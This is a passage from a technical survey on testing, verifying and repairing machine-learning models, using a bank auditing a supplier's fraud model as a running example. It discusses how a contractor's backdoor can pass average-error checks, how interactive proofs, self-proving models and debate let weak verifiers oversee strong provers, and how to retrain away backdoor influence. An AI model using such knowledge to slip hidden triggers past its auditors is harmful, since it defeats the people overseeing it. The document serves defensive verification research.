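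A tester also cannot confirm from a finite number of samples that its inputs are exactly Gaussian. Chen and colleagues therefore study *distribution-robust* testers, which may accept, reject or abstain. If such a tester accepts or rejects, its answer must meet the usual guarantee whatever the input distribution. It may abstain only when the inputs do not come from the expected distribution.

*Testable Testing* gives a general way to build one. Start with a tester that rejects distant models under every distribution but only has to accept good models under the expected one. Testing by learning has this form, because its second step compares h with the model on real inputs. Run the tester once on real inputs and once on artificial inputs from the expected distribution, and abstain if the results differ. If both runs accept, the run on real inputs shows that the model is close to the property.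 If both reject, the run on artificial inputs shows that the model doesn't have the property, since whether it does has nothing to do with the distribution. (Each run can be wrong, so the full method repeats them.)

For halfspaces, the robust tester needs on the order of n^(2/3) queries, compared with about n for a distribution-free one. But the bound includes a factor of 1/η³⁸, which is 10³⁸ at η = 0.1. Chen and colleagues did not try to reduce this factor. They list, as conjectures, several improvements that GPT-6 Astra proposed. One is that on the order of log n queries are enough if each query can depend on earlier answers.

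Allowing a tester to abstain helps a lot with some properties and much less with others. A *conjunction* outputs yes only if every fact on some list holds. The robust tester for conjunctions needs about 1/η queries when it is designed for equally likely inputs, whereas a distribution-free tester needs about n^(1/3). Adding a warning sign never changes a *monotone* rule's output from refuse to approve. If all inputs are equally likely, a tester that fixes its queries in advance needs about √n of them to test for monotonicity. If it must also detect when inputs are not equally likely, the number grows at least exponentially in n^(1/4).

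### Classes that are easier to test than to learn

Testing from samples can require fewer samples than learning, even when the distribution is unknown. Blais and colleagues prove this for monotone rules and for *juntas*, rules that depend on at most k of the n facts.

The VC dimension of monotone rules is the size of the largest set of inputs in which no input has all the warning signs of another. For forty facts, the largest such set is all the transfers with exactly twenty signs, about 138 billion of them. The tester looks for two transfers in the sample where the model refuses one but allows the other, even though the other has all the same signs and more. For n facts, it needs on the order of 2^(n/2)/η samples, which is about a million divided by η when n is forty.

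The proof relies on the birthday problem. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 days in the year. Blais and colleagues show that if the model is far from monotone, the sample is at least as likely to contain a contradictory pair as to contain some input from a certain set twice. Repeats start to appear once the sample size is about the square root of the number of inputs.

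For juntas, a list of k facts that might explain all the answers divides the inputs into 2ᵏ groups. If the list is right, the model gives the same answer throughout each group, so two samples from one group with different answers rule it out. By the birthday argument, pairs of samples from the same group appear after about 2^(k/2) samples. Ruling out every possible list takes on the order of k · 2^(k/2) · ln(n/k)/η samples. With k = 20 and n = 40, that is about 14,000/η, while learning takes at least on the order of 1,000,000/η.

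For several other classes, Blais and colleagues show that testing from samples takes nearly as many samples as learning, usually at least V/log V up to constants. These classes include intersections of halfspaces, rules based on the sign of a polynomial, and decision trees. The argument takes a large set of points such that the class can label any V of them in every way, and labels all the points at random. Some member of the class fits the labels perfectly if the distribution covers fewer than V of the points, but the labels are far from every member if it covers many more. A tester therefore has to tell whether the distribution covers few points or many, which takes about V/log V samples.

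### What queries change

A bank that can run the model can choose its queries. For juntas, according to Blais and colleagues, about k/η queries are then enough under any distribution, so about 20/η queries replace the 14,000/η samples in the example.

If all inputs are equally likely, testing can take even fewer queries. *Classes Testable with O(1/ϵ) Queries for ϵ Below an n-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) describes a tester for juntas that makes on the order of k · 2ᵏ + 1/η queries. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,200 queries for k = 5 and η = 0.001, compared with about 5,000 for the best earlier method. When η is very small, most of the queries come from the 1/η term, which no tester can avoid.

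Queries help much less in testing halfspaces under an unknown distribution. In 2007, Glasner and Servedio proved that a tester needs at least about n^(1/5) queries, and in 2022 Xi Chen and Shyamal Patel raised this lower bound to nearly n.

| Property, with η fixed | Learning from samples | Testing from samples, any distribution | Testing with queries, any distribution | Testing with queries, all inputs equally likely |
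|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace | n | n | about n | independent of n |
| Conjunction | n | about n | about n^(1/3) | independent of n |
| Depends on k of n facts | at least 2ᵏ | k · 2^(k/2) · log(n/k) | about k | about k |
| Monotone | at least 2ⁿ/√n | 2^(n/2) | exponential in n | about √n |

For halfspaces, testing is hard almost entirely because the tester doesn't know the distribution, and letting it choose its queries hardly helps. For juntas, not knowing the distribution makes little difference if the tester can make queries. A claim that "testing is as hard as learning" therefore has to specify the class, the type of access and what the tester knows about the distribution.

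It also has to specify what happens with inputs that never occur. Suppose a model may approve at most a fifth of all N possible inputs. A tester can query inputs chosen uniformly at random and count the approvals. With about 55/η² queries, it errs with probability at most a third, whatever N and D are. But this tester would also reject a model that breaks the limit only on inputs that D never produces. Blais and colleagues prove that a tester that must accept such models needs on the order of N/log N queries. For forty facts, that is about 40 billion. Requiring the tester to accept them is realistic, because training does little to constrain what a model does with inputs unlike its training data.

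### Alignment as a property

*Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) defines an aligned model as one that has a desired property. Its examples are models that predict a number. A model that predicts how long cancer patients will survive, for instance, should never predict longer survival for a later stage of the disease if everything else is equal. If a model breaks such a rule, the paper proposes adding a margin to its predictions instead of retraining it.

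1. Replace each prediction with an interval that extends λ⁻ below it and λ⁺ above it.
2. Take an input from a calibration set, change the relevant feature to another value, and compare the two intervals. The test fails if they are in the wrong order and don't overlap.
3. Choose margins just large enough that the failure rate on the calibration set, plus a small correction, is at most α.

The third step is conformal risk control, a statistical method that guarantees an expected failure rate of at most α on new data. The widened model is η-far if every function with the property falls outside its intervals on more than a fraction η of inputs. If the test fails with probability at least ρ(η) on every such model, then α ≥ P(η-far) × ρ(η), so the probability of ending up with an η-far model is at most α/ρ(η).

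For monotonicity, Overman and colleagues give ρ(η) = η². With α = 0.05, the bound would then be useful only for η above about 22%. But the formula is wrong in general. Suppose the predictions for 1,000 ordered inputs should fall steadily, but the two predictions in each neighbouring pair are swapped. Half of the predictions have to change to make the sequence monotone, so η² is about 25%. Yet a random choice of two inputs finds a reversal only once in 1,000 attempts. Margins remove small reversals like these, but not large ones. The bound α/ρ(η) is still correct if someone can find the true ρ for the data.

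Overman and colleagues tried the method on three public datasets, using models built from decision trees. They compared it with retraining under a constraint that keeps the model monotone. To measure accuracy, they turned the intervals back into single predictions. The table shows the mean squared error and, in brackets, how often the model failed the test at α = 0.05.

| Dataset | Original model | With margins | Retrained with the constraint |
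|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 10.19 (75%) | 11.42 (5%) | 16.21 (0%) |
| Age of abalone | 5.41 (58%) | 5.63 (4%) | 5.45 (0%) |
| Strength of concrete | 24.15 (47%) | 24.37 (4%) | 22.44 (0%) |

The failure rates were close to or below the target. Retraining gave more accurate predictions on two of the three datasets, though the retrained models were also trained on the calibration data. These models are small enough that retraining takes little compute, so margins are most useful to someone who can query a model but can't retrain it. Overman and colleagues also report results for concavity, but the inequality in their printed test is the one for convexity.

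They argue that such corrections will still be necessary with larger models and more data. In their analysis, each label is the sum of a part that has the property, a systematic bias that spoils it, and random noise. The model is a simplified neural network in which only the last layer is trained. A network with enough units to fit the bias learns it and therefore lacks the property, however much data it gets. Under further assumptions, a smaller network that can't fit the bias does have the property.

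### What the halfspace bound implies for large models

Bshouty and Haddad point out that a lower bound for testing one class does not in general carry over to a larger or smaller class. For example, the class of all functions contains every halfspace, but a tester for it can accept any model without looking at it. So the fact that neural networks can represent any halfspace doesn't imply that their properties are at least as hard to test as halfspaces.

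Many safety requirements, like the closed-account rule, forbid certain answers to certain inputs and allow everything else. One example is a requirement that a chatbot never give instructions for making a weapon. If someone can recognise a forbidden answer, they can test the model by random sampling, and the number of samples they need depends on η but not on how many parameters the model has.

The halfspace bound is a better guide to requirements about a model's overall form, such as "this model is equivalent to a simpler one that we understand". No single answer violates such a requirement, so the tester has to find a set of answers that no simple model could give together. If the simple model were a network with a billion parameters, its VC dimension would be roughly a billion. If testing for such a network were also as hard as learning one, a test with η = 1% would take on the order of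 100 billion samples. This is an extrapolation, because the theorems cover halfspaces and the other classes above, but not neural networks.

Unlike the tester in the theorem, the developer of a large model can also choose its queries, read the weights, and draw test prompts from a distribution it knows. But users choose the prompts after release, so a test that takes less work only because it assumes a particular distribution may not apply to those prompts.

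## Letting the trainer supply a proof

A tester working alone may need as many samples to check a linear model as to train one. But the bank's supplier has already collected data and trained the model, and it could use what it learned to help with the check. The bank can't simply believe the supplier, so the help has to come in a form that lets the bank detect lies. Computer scientists call this an *interactive proof*, in which a *prover* with large resources (the supplier) tries to convince a *verifier* with small ones (the bank).

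For some classes of models, this reduces the labelled data the bank needs from about V samples to about √V, but the supplier may need far more data than training takes.

### What the bank is promised

Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff defined *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") *verification* in their 2020 paper *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. The supplier and the bank each draw labelled samples from the same unknown distribution and exchange messages, and the bank ends with either a model or a rejection. The protocol must meet two conditions under every distribution in a stated set, for a given class of models, tolerance η and error probability β.

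- *Completeness:* if the supplier follows the protocol, then with probability at least 1 − β the bank accepts a model whose error rate is at most η above that of the best model in the class.
- *Soundness:* whatever the supplier does, the bank accepts a worse model than that with probability at most β.

Soundness holds against every supplier, even one with unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of the distribution. In the distribution-free version, both soundness and completeness (the requirement that an honest supplier succeed) also hold for every distribution. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) describe an intermediate version, which they call testable. An honest supplier has to succeed only when the inputs come from an expected distribution, but a dishonest one must fail under every distribution.

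The promise concerns average error, so it doesn't cover every input. At η = 1%, for example, the bank could accept the model with the backdoor. The promise can also be weak because it only compares the model with the best one in the class. If the best one errs on 30% of transfers, the bank may get one that errs on 31%.

### Measuring the best possible error

The bank can measure a proposed model's error rate by itself, with on the order of 1/η² labelled samples, whatever V is. If it knows that some model in the class is perfect, this measurement is enough, and the number of samples saved compared with learning grows without limit as V grows. Otherwise the problem is harder, because the bank must also find out how well the best model in the class does. A model that errs on 15% of transfers may be excellent for its class or poor.

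The supplier can help by proving that no rule in the class does well. Suppose each rule refuses every transfer above some cut-off and approves the rest. The supplier points out that 10% of all transfers are fraudulent and under $1,000, while another 10% are honest and over $5,000. A cut-off of $5,000 or less wrongly refuses the whole honest group, and a higher one wrongly approves the whole fraudulent group. Every rule in the class therefore errs on at least 10% of transfers, and the bank needs only enough samples to check the two percentages.

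### The protocol for unions of intervals

Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, give a protocol for a much richer class. Suppose each transfer has a risk score between 0 and 1, and each model in the class refuses the transfers whose scores fall in any of k intervals. This class has V = 2k.

1. The supplier cuts the range of scores into 12k/η slices that each contain the same number of its own samples. It sends the bank the boundaries and a table showing what share of all its samples falls in each slice with each label, "approve" or "refuse".
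2. The bank rejects unless the two shares in every slice add up to η/(12k).
3. The bank draws its own labelled samples, on the order of √k/η^2.5 of them, and notes only the slice and label of each.
4. The bank runs an identity tester, an algorithm that checks whether samples come from a distribution someone has fully described. If the table gives any event a probability that is wrong by more than η/6, the tester very probably rejects it.
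5. If the table passes, the bank computes which union of k intervals has the lowest error on it, and uses that as its model. This step takes no more data.

With k = 10 and η = 0.1, there are 1,200 slices and 2,400 combinations of slice and label. Ten intervals have 20 endpoints, so any model in the class changes its answer inside at most 20 slices. In every other slice, the model gives a single answer, so the label alone determines whether it is right. According to the table, those 20 slices contain 20/1,200 of all transfers, which is η/6. A table that passes may be wrong by another η/6, so the slices contain at most η/3 of all transfers. Adding the table's possible error of η/6 on the other slices, the table gives every model's error rate to within η/2. The model with the lowest error rate on the table therefore has a true error rate within η of the lowest in the class.

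The bank can catch a false table without estimating all 2,400 shares by counting pairs of samples that match in both slice and label. Suppose the true labels follow a rule with ten intervals, but the supplier reports an even split of labels in every slice. According to this table, every model errs half the time, so a useless model looks as good as any other. If the table were true, 200 samples would contain about 8 matching pairs. In reality, nearly every slice has only one label, so the samples contain about 17. The supplier has to send the table before it sees the bank's samples, because otherwise it could adjust the table to fit them.

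### How much the bank saves and what the supplier pays

Mutreja and Shafer also prove that the bank needs on the order of √V/η² samples if the protocol must work under every distribution. This holds for every class, even if the supplier knows the distribution exactly.

To see why, suppose the class can label V equally likely inputs in every possible way. In one world the labels are coin tosses, so every model errs half the time. In the other, one label is slightly more likely than the other for each input, so some model does better. A dishonest supplier in the second world can behave exactly as an honest one would in the first, so the bank must tell the worlds apart using its own samples. The samples look the same in both worlds until some input appears twice. By the birthday argument, repeats start after about √V samples, and a small bias takes more samples to detect.

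For V = 1,000,000, the bank needs about 1,000 samples with a proof from the trainer and about 1,000,000 to learn by itself. Both figures omit constants and a factor of 1/η². The interval protocol has a slightly worse dependence on η, which Bun and colleagues removed by using a better tester. The guaranteed minimum is much smaller than 1,000/η² (200 samples at η = 0.1) because the constant in its derivation is tiny.

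The supplier needs far more samples. The tester in the interval protocol is guaranteed to accept an honest table only if the table's error is about √V times smaller than the bank's tolerance. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so this takes about V times as many samples as learning does. The total is on the order of V², or a trillion samples for V = 1,000,000 and a fixed η. The protocol therefore increases the total amount of data used, and makes sense only if data is very easy for the supplier to get and scarce for the bank. Bun and colleagues leave this requirement out by assuming that the supplier already knows the distribution, though they suspect that versions of their protocols that need fewer samples exist.

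They also give the first protocol of this kind for unions of k separate rectangles. The number of samples the bank needs grows as k^(6/7) times a power of log k, and in the plane that power is 2. If learning takes k samples and constants are 1, the bank needs fewer samples than learning does only when there are more than about 10²⁴ rectangles.

For other classes, a proof hardly helps. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* constructs a class of models with about V² possible inputs, in which every model outputs "no" on exactly half of them. In the hard case, the right answer is always "yes", so the best model is the one whose "no" inputs have the least total probability. To find it, the bank has to learn which inputs are more likely, and with V² inputs it takes about V samples before any input repeats. Verification then needs as many samples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor.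 This bound applies only if the bank must choose a model from the class. Otherwise, it could use a model that always outputs "yes" and makes no mistakes.

The supplier may also be able to find out the right answer for any input, while the bank has only past cases. In that situation, if all inputs are equally likely, the bank can verify rules made of a few weighted products of facts, like those the Goldreich–Levin algorithm found in suspect models. The bank runs that algorithm and sends the algorithm's questions to the supplier, mixed with others whose answers the bank already knows from its past cases. A supplier that lies often is likely to be caught on one of those. The bank can verify parity rules this way, although it probably couldn't learn them efficiently by itself from noisy random cases.

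### Proofs about training

A supplier could instead prove that it trained the model as agreed. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) distinguishes a *proof of learning*, which certifies that a model came from certain data and settings, from a *proof of inference*, which certifies that an output came from a certain model. A proof of learning might suit a bank that only wants to know whether the supplier used the dishonest contractor's records. It doesn't show that the model is good, because the data may be unrepresentative or the training may have settled on a poor solution.

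*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) connects the training to the bank's own data. It covers algorithms that learn from averages over the data, such as the average gradient at the current weights. The trainer publishes every average its algorithm received. The bank replays the algorithm with these averages and uses one sample of its own data to check that they are all accurate. If they are, the model is as good for the bank as one the bank could have trained itself with the same algorithm.

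Checking takes less data than training because the list of questions is already fixed. During training, each question depends on earlier answers, so reusing the same data can lead to overfitting. The best methods for avoiding this need data in proportion to the square root of the number of questions, while the bank needs data in proportion only to the logarithm of that number. For a million questions, that is 1,000 compared with 14, ignoring constants and a shared factor for accuracy. Unlike the interval protocol, this protocol requires no more data from the trainer than training does.

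However, replaying the algorithm takes the bank about as much computation as running it. The certificate also grows with the number of questions. If every weight's gradient at every step counts as a question, a million steps with a billion weights produce 10¹⁵ answers. At an accuracy of 0.01, each answer takes about 7 bits, so the certificate would take up almost a petabyte.

Another kind of proof concerns estimates of how much each training record affected a model, which the bank could use to learn what the contractor had changed. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025), the prover does most of the computation to test such an estimate, and the verifier repeats a random part of it. This reduces the verifier's work from the order of 1/η³ evaluations to 1/η², where η is now the allowed error in the estimate. Each evaluation requires training a model on a subset of the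 records. At η = 0.01 the verifier still has to train about 10,000 models, so a bank that only wants to remove the contractor's influence would do better to retrain once.

### Proofs about a finished model

Suppose a supplier claims that people find 80% of its chatbot's answers useful, and an auditor wants to detect an error of more than one percentage point. The auditor, working alone, would have to pay people to judge about 10,000 answers. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) show how to move most of this work to the supplier in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*. In the simplest version, the auditor draws 10,000 prompts, the supplier sends back a verdict on each answer, and the auditor checks 300 of the verdicts at random. If the supplier has shifted the average by a percentage point, at least 1% of its verdicts are false, and the chance that all 300 checks miss them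 is less than 5%.

For a margin of g, the auditor judges on the order of 1/g answers and the supplier judges on the order of 1/g². Couteau and colleagues argue that the supplier should do this extra work because it wants the certificate and usually has more resources. But the auditor still has to collect about 1/g² real prompts, and they prove that no help from the supplier can reduce this number when the rate is well away from 0% and 100%. If a public program generates the prompts, the auditor has to generate only about 1/g of them, but the certificate then covers only prompts from that program.

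The supplier and the auditor may also honestly disagree about which answers are useful. The protocols still work if the margin is more than twice the average disagreement. For example, if the two sides' judges disagree about 1% of answers, the auditor can't use the protocols to check a claim to within two percentage points or less.

### Proofs of single answers

None of the proofs so far covers every input. A model can come closer to doing so by proving each answer as it gives it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes *self-proving models*, which Noga Amit and colleagues developed. A fixed verifier questions the model about each answer and must reject false ones whatever the model does. But the model's ability to prove its correct answers holds only on average over a distribution of inputs.

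With this arrangement, a backdoor can still stop the model from proving a correct answer, but it can make the verifier accept a wrong one only with the small probability the proof system allows. The user has to run the verifier on every answer, though, and the method works only for tasks that have a proof system.

Tasks that depend on human judgement are harder. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider a model that writes a long legal contract, where a full review would ask a human expert about every passage. They assume that the review's verdict is *robust*, meaning that it stays the same even if some fraction of the expert's answers are wrong. If that fraction is 1%, a verifier can check the verdict with about 100 questions, up to a constant factor, however many the full review would need. This version is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Other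 versions are secure against provers with unlimited computing power but take more work.

In an older proposal, *debate*, two models argue in front of a human judge. The verdict doesn't have to be robust, but the models must be equally capable and at least one of them must be honest. Chen and colleagues doubt that these conditions are realistic.

Robustness is a reasonable assumption for an overall judgement of quality, but many safety requirements aren't robust. Suppose a contract has 100,000 clauses and the verdict should be "reject" if even one is dangerous. Changing one answer can then change the verdict, so the method needs about 100,000 questions, as many as the full review. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that a single prover can't avoid this in general, because the verifier has to check every answer the verdict depends on.

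## Paying according to the difficulty of the model at hand

With a proof from the trainer, the bank only has to check the answers that the verdict depends on. A checker without a proof can't do better, but it might do nearly as well on every model, taking a long time only when no short proof exists. The bank would then have a guarantee that covers all starting models, and checking the easy ones would take little computation.

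The name for this is *instance-optimality*, and the definition comes from Fagin, Lotem and Naor, in *Optimal Aggregation Algorithms for Middleware*, first presented in 2001. An algorithm B is instance-optimal if there are constants c and c′ such that, for every correct algorithm A and every input x,

cost(B, x) ≤ c · cost(A, x) + c′.

The constant c is the *optimality ratio*. The designer of A may know x in advance, as long as A would still give the right answer on every other input. On x, A must therefore do enough work to rule out every input with a different answer, and that amount of work is the length of the shortest proof.

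Binary search is optimal in the worst case but not instance-optimal. Finding a name in a sorted list of a million takes up to 20 probes. Someone who already knows where the name belongs can confirm that it is there with one probe, or that it is missing by checking the two neighbouring entries. This gap grows with the length of the list, so binary search does not always stay within a constant factor of the fewest probes possible.

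### The threshold algorithm

Suppose the bank wants to find the riskiest of five transfers. One department scores the amounts and another scores the destinations, and each keeps a list sorted from highest score to lowest.

| Transfer | Amount | Destination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

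The threshold algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Read the next entry in each list, look up that transfer's other score and add the two.
2. Add the last score read from one list to the last score read from the other. This is the threshold, the highest total that any unread transfer could have.
3. Stop if the best total so far is at least the threshold.

The first round finds A and D, each with a total of 1.2, and the threshold is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. The second round finds B in both lists. Its total is 1.6 and the threshold is now 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so the algorithm stops without reading C or E. It would stop at the same point even if a million more transfers came below these in both lists. If the bank ran out of time after the first round, it would know that no transfer's total was more than 1.5 times A's.

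A rival algorithm that always stopped after one round here would be wrong on some other table, because an unread transfer could score 0.9 on both lists. Fagin and colleagues use this observation to prove that, with two lists and look-ups counted the same as reads, the threshold algorithm needs at most four times as many look-ups and reads as any correct rival, plus four.

The proof has to exclude lucky guesses, because no algorithm is instance-optimal if its rivals may make them. Suppose there are 2,001 transfers, the two lists rank them in opposite orders, and a transfer's risk is the lower of its two scores. The top 1,001 entries in each list score 1 and the others score 0, so only the middle transfer has a risk of 1. A rival that happens to look up that transfer first finishes after two look-ups, while an algorithm that looks up only transfers it has already found in a list needs at least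 1,001 reads.

### The shortest proof that a model is safe

A *certificate* is a smallest set of answers that settles a question about a model. Suppose the bank can only query the model and wants to know whether any of its N inputs gets an unsafe answer. If one does, that answer alone is a certificate. Otherwise, the certificate contains all N answers, because any input left out could get an unsafe answer. Allowing a small chance of error hardly changes this, as the proof with a hidden input showed.

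Every correct checker must therefore be nearly exhaustive on the models the bank hopes to approve. An instance-optimal checker would save work only on the models the bank is going to reject.

*Instance Complexity and Unlabeled Certificates in the Decision Tree Model* (Grossman, Komargodski and Naor, 2020) shows that checking whether a model has any unsafe input has no instance-optimal algorithm, meaning one that does about as well on every model as an algorithm designed for that model. For any order of queries, there is a model whose only unsafe input comes last, while an algorithm designed for that model would query that input first and stop. Querying in a random order only halves the average number of queries in this case, so with forty facts the checker still needs about 550 billion.

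Grossman and colleagues also show how to calculate, up to a constant factor, the number of queries the best rival needs when it may make random choices. Their method assigns each input a probability of being queried and minimizes the sum of these probabilities. For every set of inputs whose answers, if all reversed, would change the verdict, the probabilities must add up to at least 1. In a safe model, reversing any single answer changes the verdict, so every probability must be 1 and the sum is N. In a model with one unsafe answer, only reversing that answer alone makes the model safe, so the sum is 1.

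All this assumes that the bank can't read the weights. If it can, proofs of safety may be much shorter, like the forty additions for a linear rule. The bank could then run a fast relaxation first and a complete verifier only if the relaxation is inconclusive, so networks that are easy to certify would need little computation.

### Which questions have an instance-optimal algorithm

Sometimes an instance-optimal algorithm exists only because no model is easy. Any algorithm that correctly determines whether the number of unsafe answers is odd must make all N queries on every model, so checking every answer is instance-optimal. Grossman and colleagues prove that the same is true of almost all yes-or-no questions about N answers.

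A more useful example is comparing two binary numbers to find the larger. *Instance complexity of Boolean functions* (2023) analyses the obvious method, which compares the numbers digit by digit from the left and stops at the first difference. If the first ten digits agree and the eleventh digits differ, the method reads 22 digits. The shortest proof needs only 12. It uses both digits of the eleventh pair but only one from each of the first ten, which is enough to show that the smaller number doesn't have the larger digit in that position. The method never reads more than twice as many digits as the shortest proof, although some pairs of numbers take far longer to compare than others.

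Combining instance-optimal algorithms can produce one that is not instance-optimal. Grossman and colleagues construct a question about n bits that has an instance-optimal algorithm, then use the answers from n copies of the question as the input bits to another copy. For the combined question, an algorithm that is told which copy matters needs on the order of n queries on some inputs, while any algorithm without that information needs on the order of n². A safety check built from instance-optimal parts may therefore be far from instance-optimal.

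Asking only for an approximate answer doesn't help much either. A competing algorithm with a complete list of the model's supposed answers can check on the order of 1/η random ones against the real model, then use the list to determine the verdict. To match this, a property tester must also use a number of queries that doesn't depend on N. When all inputs are equally likely, the test for juntas meets this requirement, but the test for monotonicity doesn't.

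These rivals start with exact information about where to look, so Grossman and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison. In their *unlabelled* version, the rival gets the right answers in an unknown order, which reveals only how many there are of each kind. The table gives the number of queries up to constant factors.

| Question | Rival with the full list | Rival with the list in unknown order | Algorithm with no list |
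|---|---|---|---|
| Is any answer unsafe, if m are? | 1 | N/m | N/m |
| Is any answer unsafe, if none are? | N | N | N |
| Are more than half unsafe, if the share is ½ + g? | 1/g | 1/g² | (1/g²) · log log N |
| Is the number of unsafe answers odd? | N | N | N |

Querying inputs in random order is instance-optimal against this weaker rival for finding an unsafe answer. Knowing that there are 1,000 unsafe answers among a million doesn't help anyone find one faster. But the second row is the one that matters for approving a model, and it hasn't changed.

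The third row is more encouraging. The algorithm samples answers at random, and each time the sample size reaches a power of two, it stops if one side's lead is too large to be chance. It doesn't need to know g in advance, which increases the number of samples by a factor of only log log N, about 3 for forty facts.

The same approach should work for a limit other than one half, such as an error rate of 1%. If we accept a 5% chance of a wrong verdict in either direction, it takes about 600 samples to tell a model with an error rate of 0.1% from one at the limit, and about 100,000 for a model at 0.9%. A test that stops early without the margin being known in advance would need somewhat more samples. The bank was hoping for this kind of guarantee, which covers every model and takes the fewest samples for the clearly good ones, but it applies only to the error rate.

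The unlabelled comparison is also relevant to backdoors in hash functions, which turn inputs into codes. Cryptographers want it to be hard to find a *collision*, two inputs with the same code. If a function maps n inputs to n codes at random, finding one takes about √n queries. Someone who designs a function with an unusual structure might find one much faster, but Ben-Eliezer, Grossman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Collision Detection is Instance Õptimal Under the Birthday Threshold* that structure alone gives the designer little advantage. Suppose someone who knows the structure, but not which input is at which position in it, can find a collision in q queries, with q somewhat below √n. Then one public algorithm can find a collision in on the order of q × log n queries.

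That algorithm starts from random inputs and applies the function repeatedly to each, producing a chain of outputs. The best chain length isn't known in advance, so the algorithm runs about log n searches in parallel, with limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. With n = 2⁴⁰, log n is 40, so if a designer needs 1,000 queries, the algorithm needs about 40,000, ignoring constant factors. The usual √n search needs about a million.

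The theorem doesn't cover a designer who remembers one colliding pair and can produce it in two queries. The bank's contractor is in that position, since he knows his own trigger. Colliding pairs are also unusual, because knowing the structure can help much more in other searches. According to *On the instance optimality of detecting collisions and subgraphs* (2023), it can reduce the number of queries by far more than a logarithmic factor when the goal is to find an input that the function maps to itself, or several inputs that share a code.

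### Comparing a distribution with a known reference

Matching the effort to the difficulty of the case works well for checking a distribution. The bank's distribution-specific guarantees hold only while transfers arrive with the expected frequencies. Suppose the bank knows exactly how often each of k kinds of transfer occurs at head office and wants to know whether a branch has the same frequencies. This is identity testing, which the bank used earlier to check a supplier's table. The tester samples transfers from the branch and should accept if all the frequencies are the same and reject if the absolute differences add up to at least η.

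Valiant and Valiant, in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, found the number of samples this takes for every reference distribution, up to constant factors in the number and in η. If p₁, p₂, … are the reference probabilities, it is usually on the order of

‖p‖₂⸝₃ / η², where ‖p‖₂⸝₃ = (p₁^(2/3) + p₂^(2/3) + …)^(3/2).

This quantity is called the 2/3-norm. The exact theorem leaves out the most common kind, as well as the rarest kinds up to a total probability of about η, and always requires at least 1/η samples.

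If all k kinds are equally likely, the sum is k × k^(−2/3) = k^(1/3), and the norm is √k. With k = one million and η = 0.1, the test takes on the order of 100,000 samples, while learning the branch's distribution takes on the order of 100 million. Testing against a less even reference takes fewer samples. If 100 kinds share 99.5% of the probability equally and the rest of the million share 0.5%, the theorem excludes the rare kinds, the norm is about 10, and the test takes on the order of 1,000 samples.

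The test counts how often each kind appears. If kind i appears Xᵢ times in m samples, the main statistic is the sum over all but the most common and the rarest kinds of

((Xᵢ − mpᵢ)² − Xᵢ) / pᵢ^(2/3),

and the tester rejects if this is too large. (It checks the rarest kinds only as a group.) When a kind is so rare that mpᵢ is close to zero, the numerator is about Xᵢ² − Xᵢ, which is zero whether the kind appears once or not at all. Only repeats count, so chance appearances of rare kinds add little noise. Pearson's chi-squared test, the standard method since 1900, lacks this correction and needs on the order of k samples for a uniform reference instead of √k.

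The guarantee holds for every distribution the branch might have, but the number of samples needed depends on the reference distribution. In a later chapter, *Instance Optimal Distribution Testing and Learning*, Valiant and Valiant describe the test as optimal for the known distribution and worst-case over the unknown one. The test therefore takes as many samples for a branch that is very different from head office as for one that only just fails. Acceptance is also guaranteed only for an exact match, and real branches will never match head office exactly.

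Knowing the reference distribution can greatly reduce the number of samples a tester needs. Suppose m samples would be enough to tell two fully described distributions apart. Valiant and Valiant cite earlier work showing that a tester with only samples from both may need at least about m^(7/6), and that m^(3/2) is enough up to logarithmic factors. For m = 10,000, that is between about 46,000 and a million samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

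When the number of outcomes is enormous, even its square root is too many samples to collect. *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (2020), a thesis that covers certifying random samplers, uses the same bound to derive an impossibility result. If a chatbot wrote 100-word responses, choosing each word evenly between two options, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible responses, and testing their distribution would take on the order of 10¹⁵ samples even before dividing by η². Identity testing could monitor a chatbot's choice among a few thousand categories of response, but not its full range of text.

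### A repair that runs longer from a worse start

The argument that a universal repair must take as much compute as training doesn't apply to a repair whose running time depends on the starting model. Such a repair can measure the model it receives and run longer if the model is bad, and its guarantee can still hold for every starting model.

The simplest version is to test the old model and retrain only if it fails. Suppose the bank wants an error rate of at most 1%, and the models have V = 1,000,000, so retraining takes on the order of 100 million labelled samples. The bank first checks 299 of the old model's answers and keeps the model if all of them are right. Any model with an error rate above 1% passes this test less than 5% of the time. If nine in ten old models are perfect, the bank needs on average about a tenth as many labelled samples as it would if it always retrained. A model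 with an error rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time, so a test that allows a few errors would lead to less unnecessary retraining.

The contractor's backdoor would probably pass this test, because the promise is only about average error. To promise that the result is indistinguishable from a retrained model, the repair has to know how far it still is from the retrained model, without retraining. For strongly convex losses this is easy. If the curvature is at least µ everywhere, then at any model,

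distance to the best model ≤ (length of the average gradient on the retain set) / µ.

Gradient descent calculates this gradient at every step anyway, so the measurement is free. The repair can therefore work as follows.

1. Run gradient descent on the retain set until the gradient is shorter than µr, where r is a small distance fixed in advance.
2. Add enough Gaussian noise to hide a distance of 2r.

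Step 1 brings every starting model within r of the same best model, so any two are then at most 2r apart. The outputs are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable even if the contractor chose the starting weights himself. The amount of noise must not depend on the starting model, because otherwise an observer could use the noise to tell a close start from a distant one.

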